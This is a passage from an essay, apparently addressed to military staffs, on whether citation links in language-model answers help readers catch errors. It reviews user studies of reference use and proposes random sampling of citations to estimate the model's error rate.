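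Links to sources should pass this test, because they let users catch false claims as well as confirm true ones. Some evidence supports this. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources made them rely less on the wrong ones. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports that people who verified sources were better at judging when to rely on an answer, though they still accepted some answers they should have rejected.

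But links can help only people who use them, and few do. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. On every chatbot, students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5, even for chatbots with poor references. The sample was tiny and the students had nothing at stake, but they had been asked to judge accuracy, unlike an officer skimming a draft.

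People often check an answer only when something looks wrong. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* said, "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct." But an invented paragraph number in the correct format does not seem strange, and a row of links may even make it look more trustworthy to someone who never opens them.

More detailed links do not necessarily solve the problem. Like HemingwAI, PaperTrail splits answers into claims and shows the evidence for each. It also shows what the answer left out. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had 26 researchers edit text from a language model, once with PaperTrail and once with ordinary citations. The researchers trusted the model significantly less with PaperTrail, but they did not edit its text more. The team concluded that people kept relying on the model to avoid a demanding task. Participants also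 found the display cluttered when time was short.

The team measured reliance by counting the fewest single-character changes needed to turn the model's text into the participant's version, adjusted for length. This measure misses some careful work, because a person who checks a claim and finds it correct changes nothing. It also counts a new comma as a change and gives no extra weight to removing a false claim. Still, the result gives staffs reason to doubt that a better display will change what tired people do.

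A staff can assign officers to check the model's citations instead of leaving it to each reader. If they look up 60 citations chosen at random from a month of drafts and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the model gets fewer than one citation in 20 wrong. At two minutes a citation, six officers with links to the cited pages could finish in about 20 minutes each. Their colleagues would then have a reliability figure for that one task, but the check would need repeating whenever the model or the library changed.
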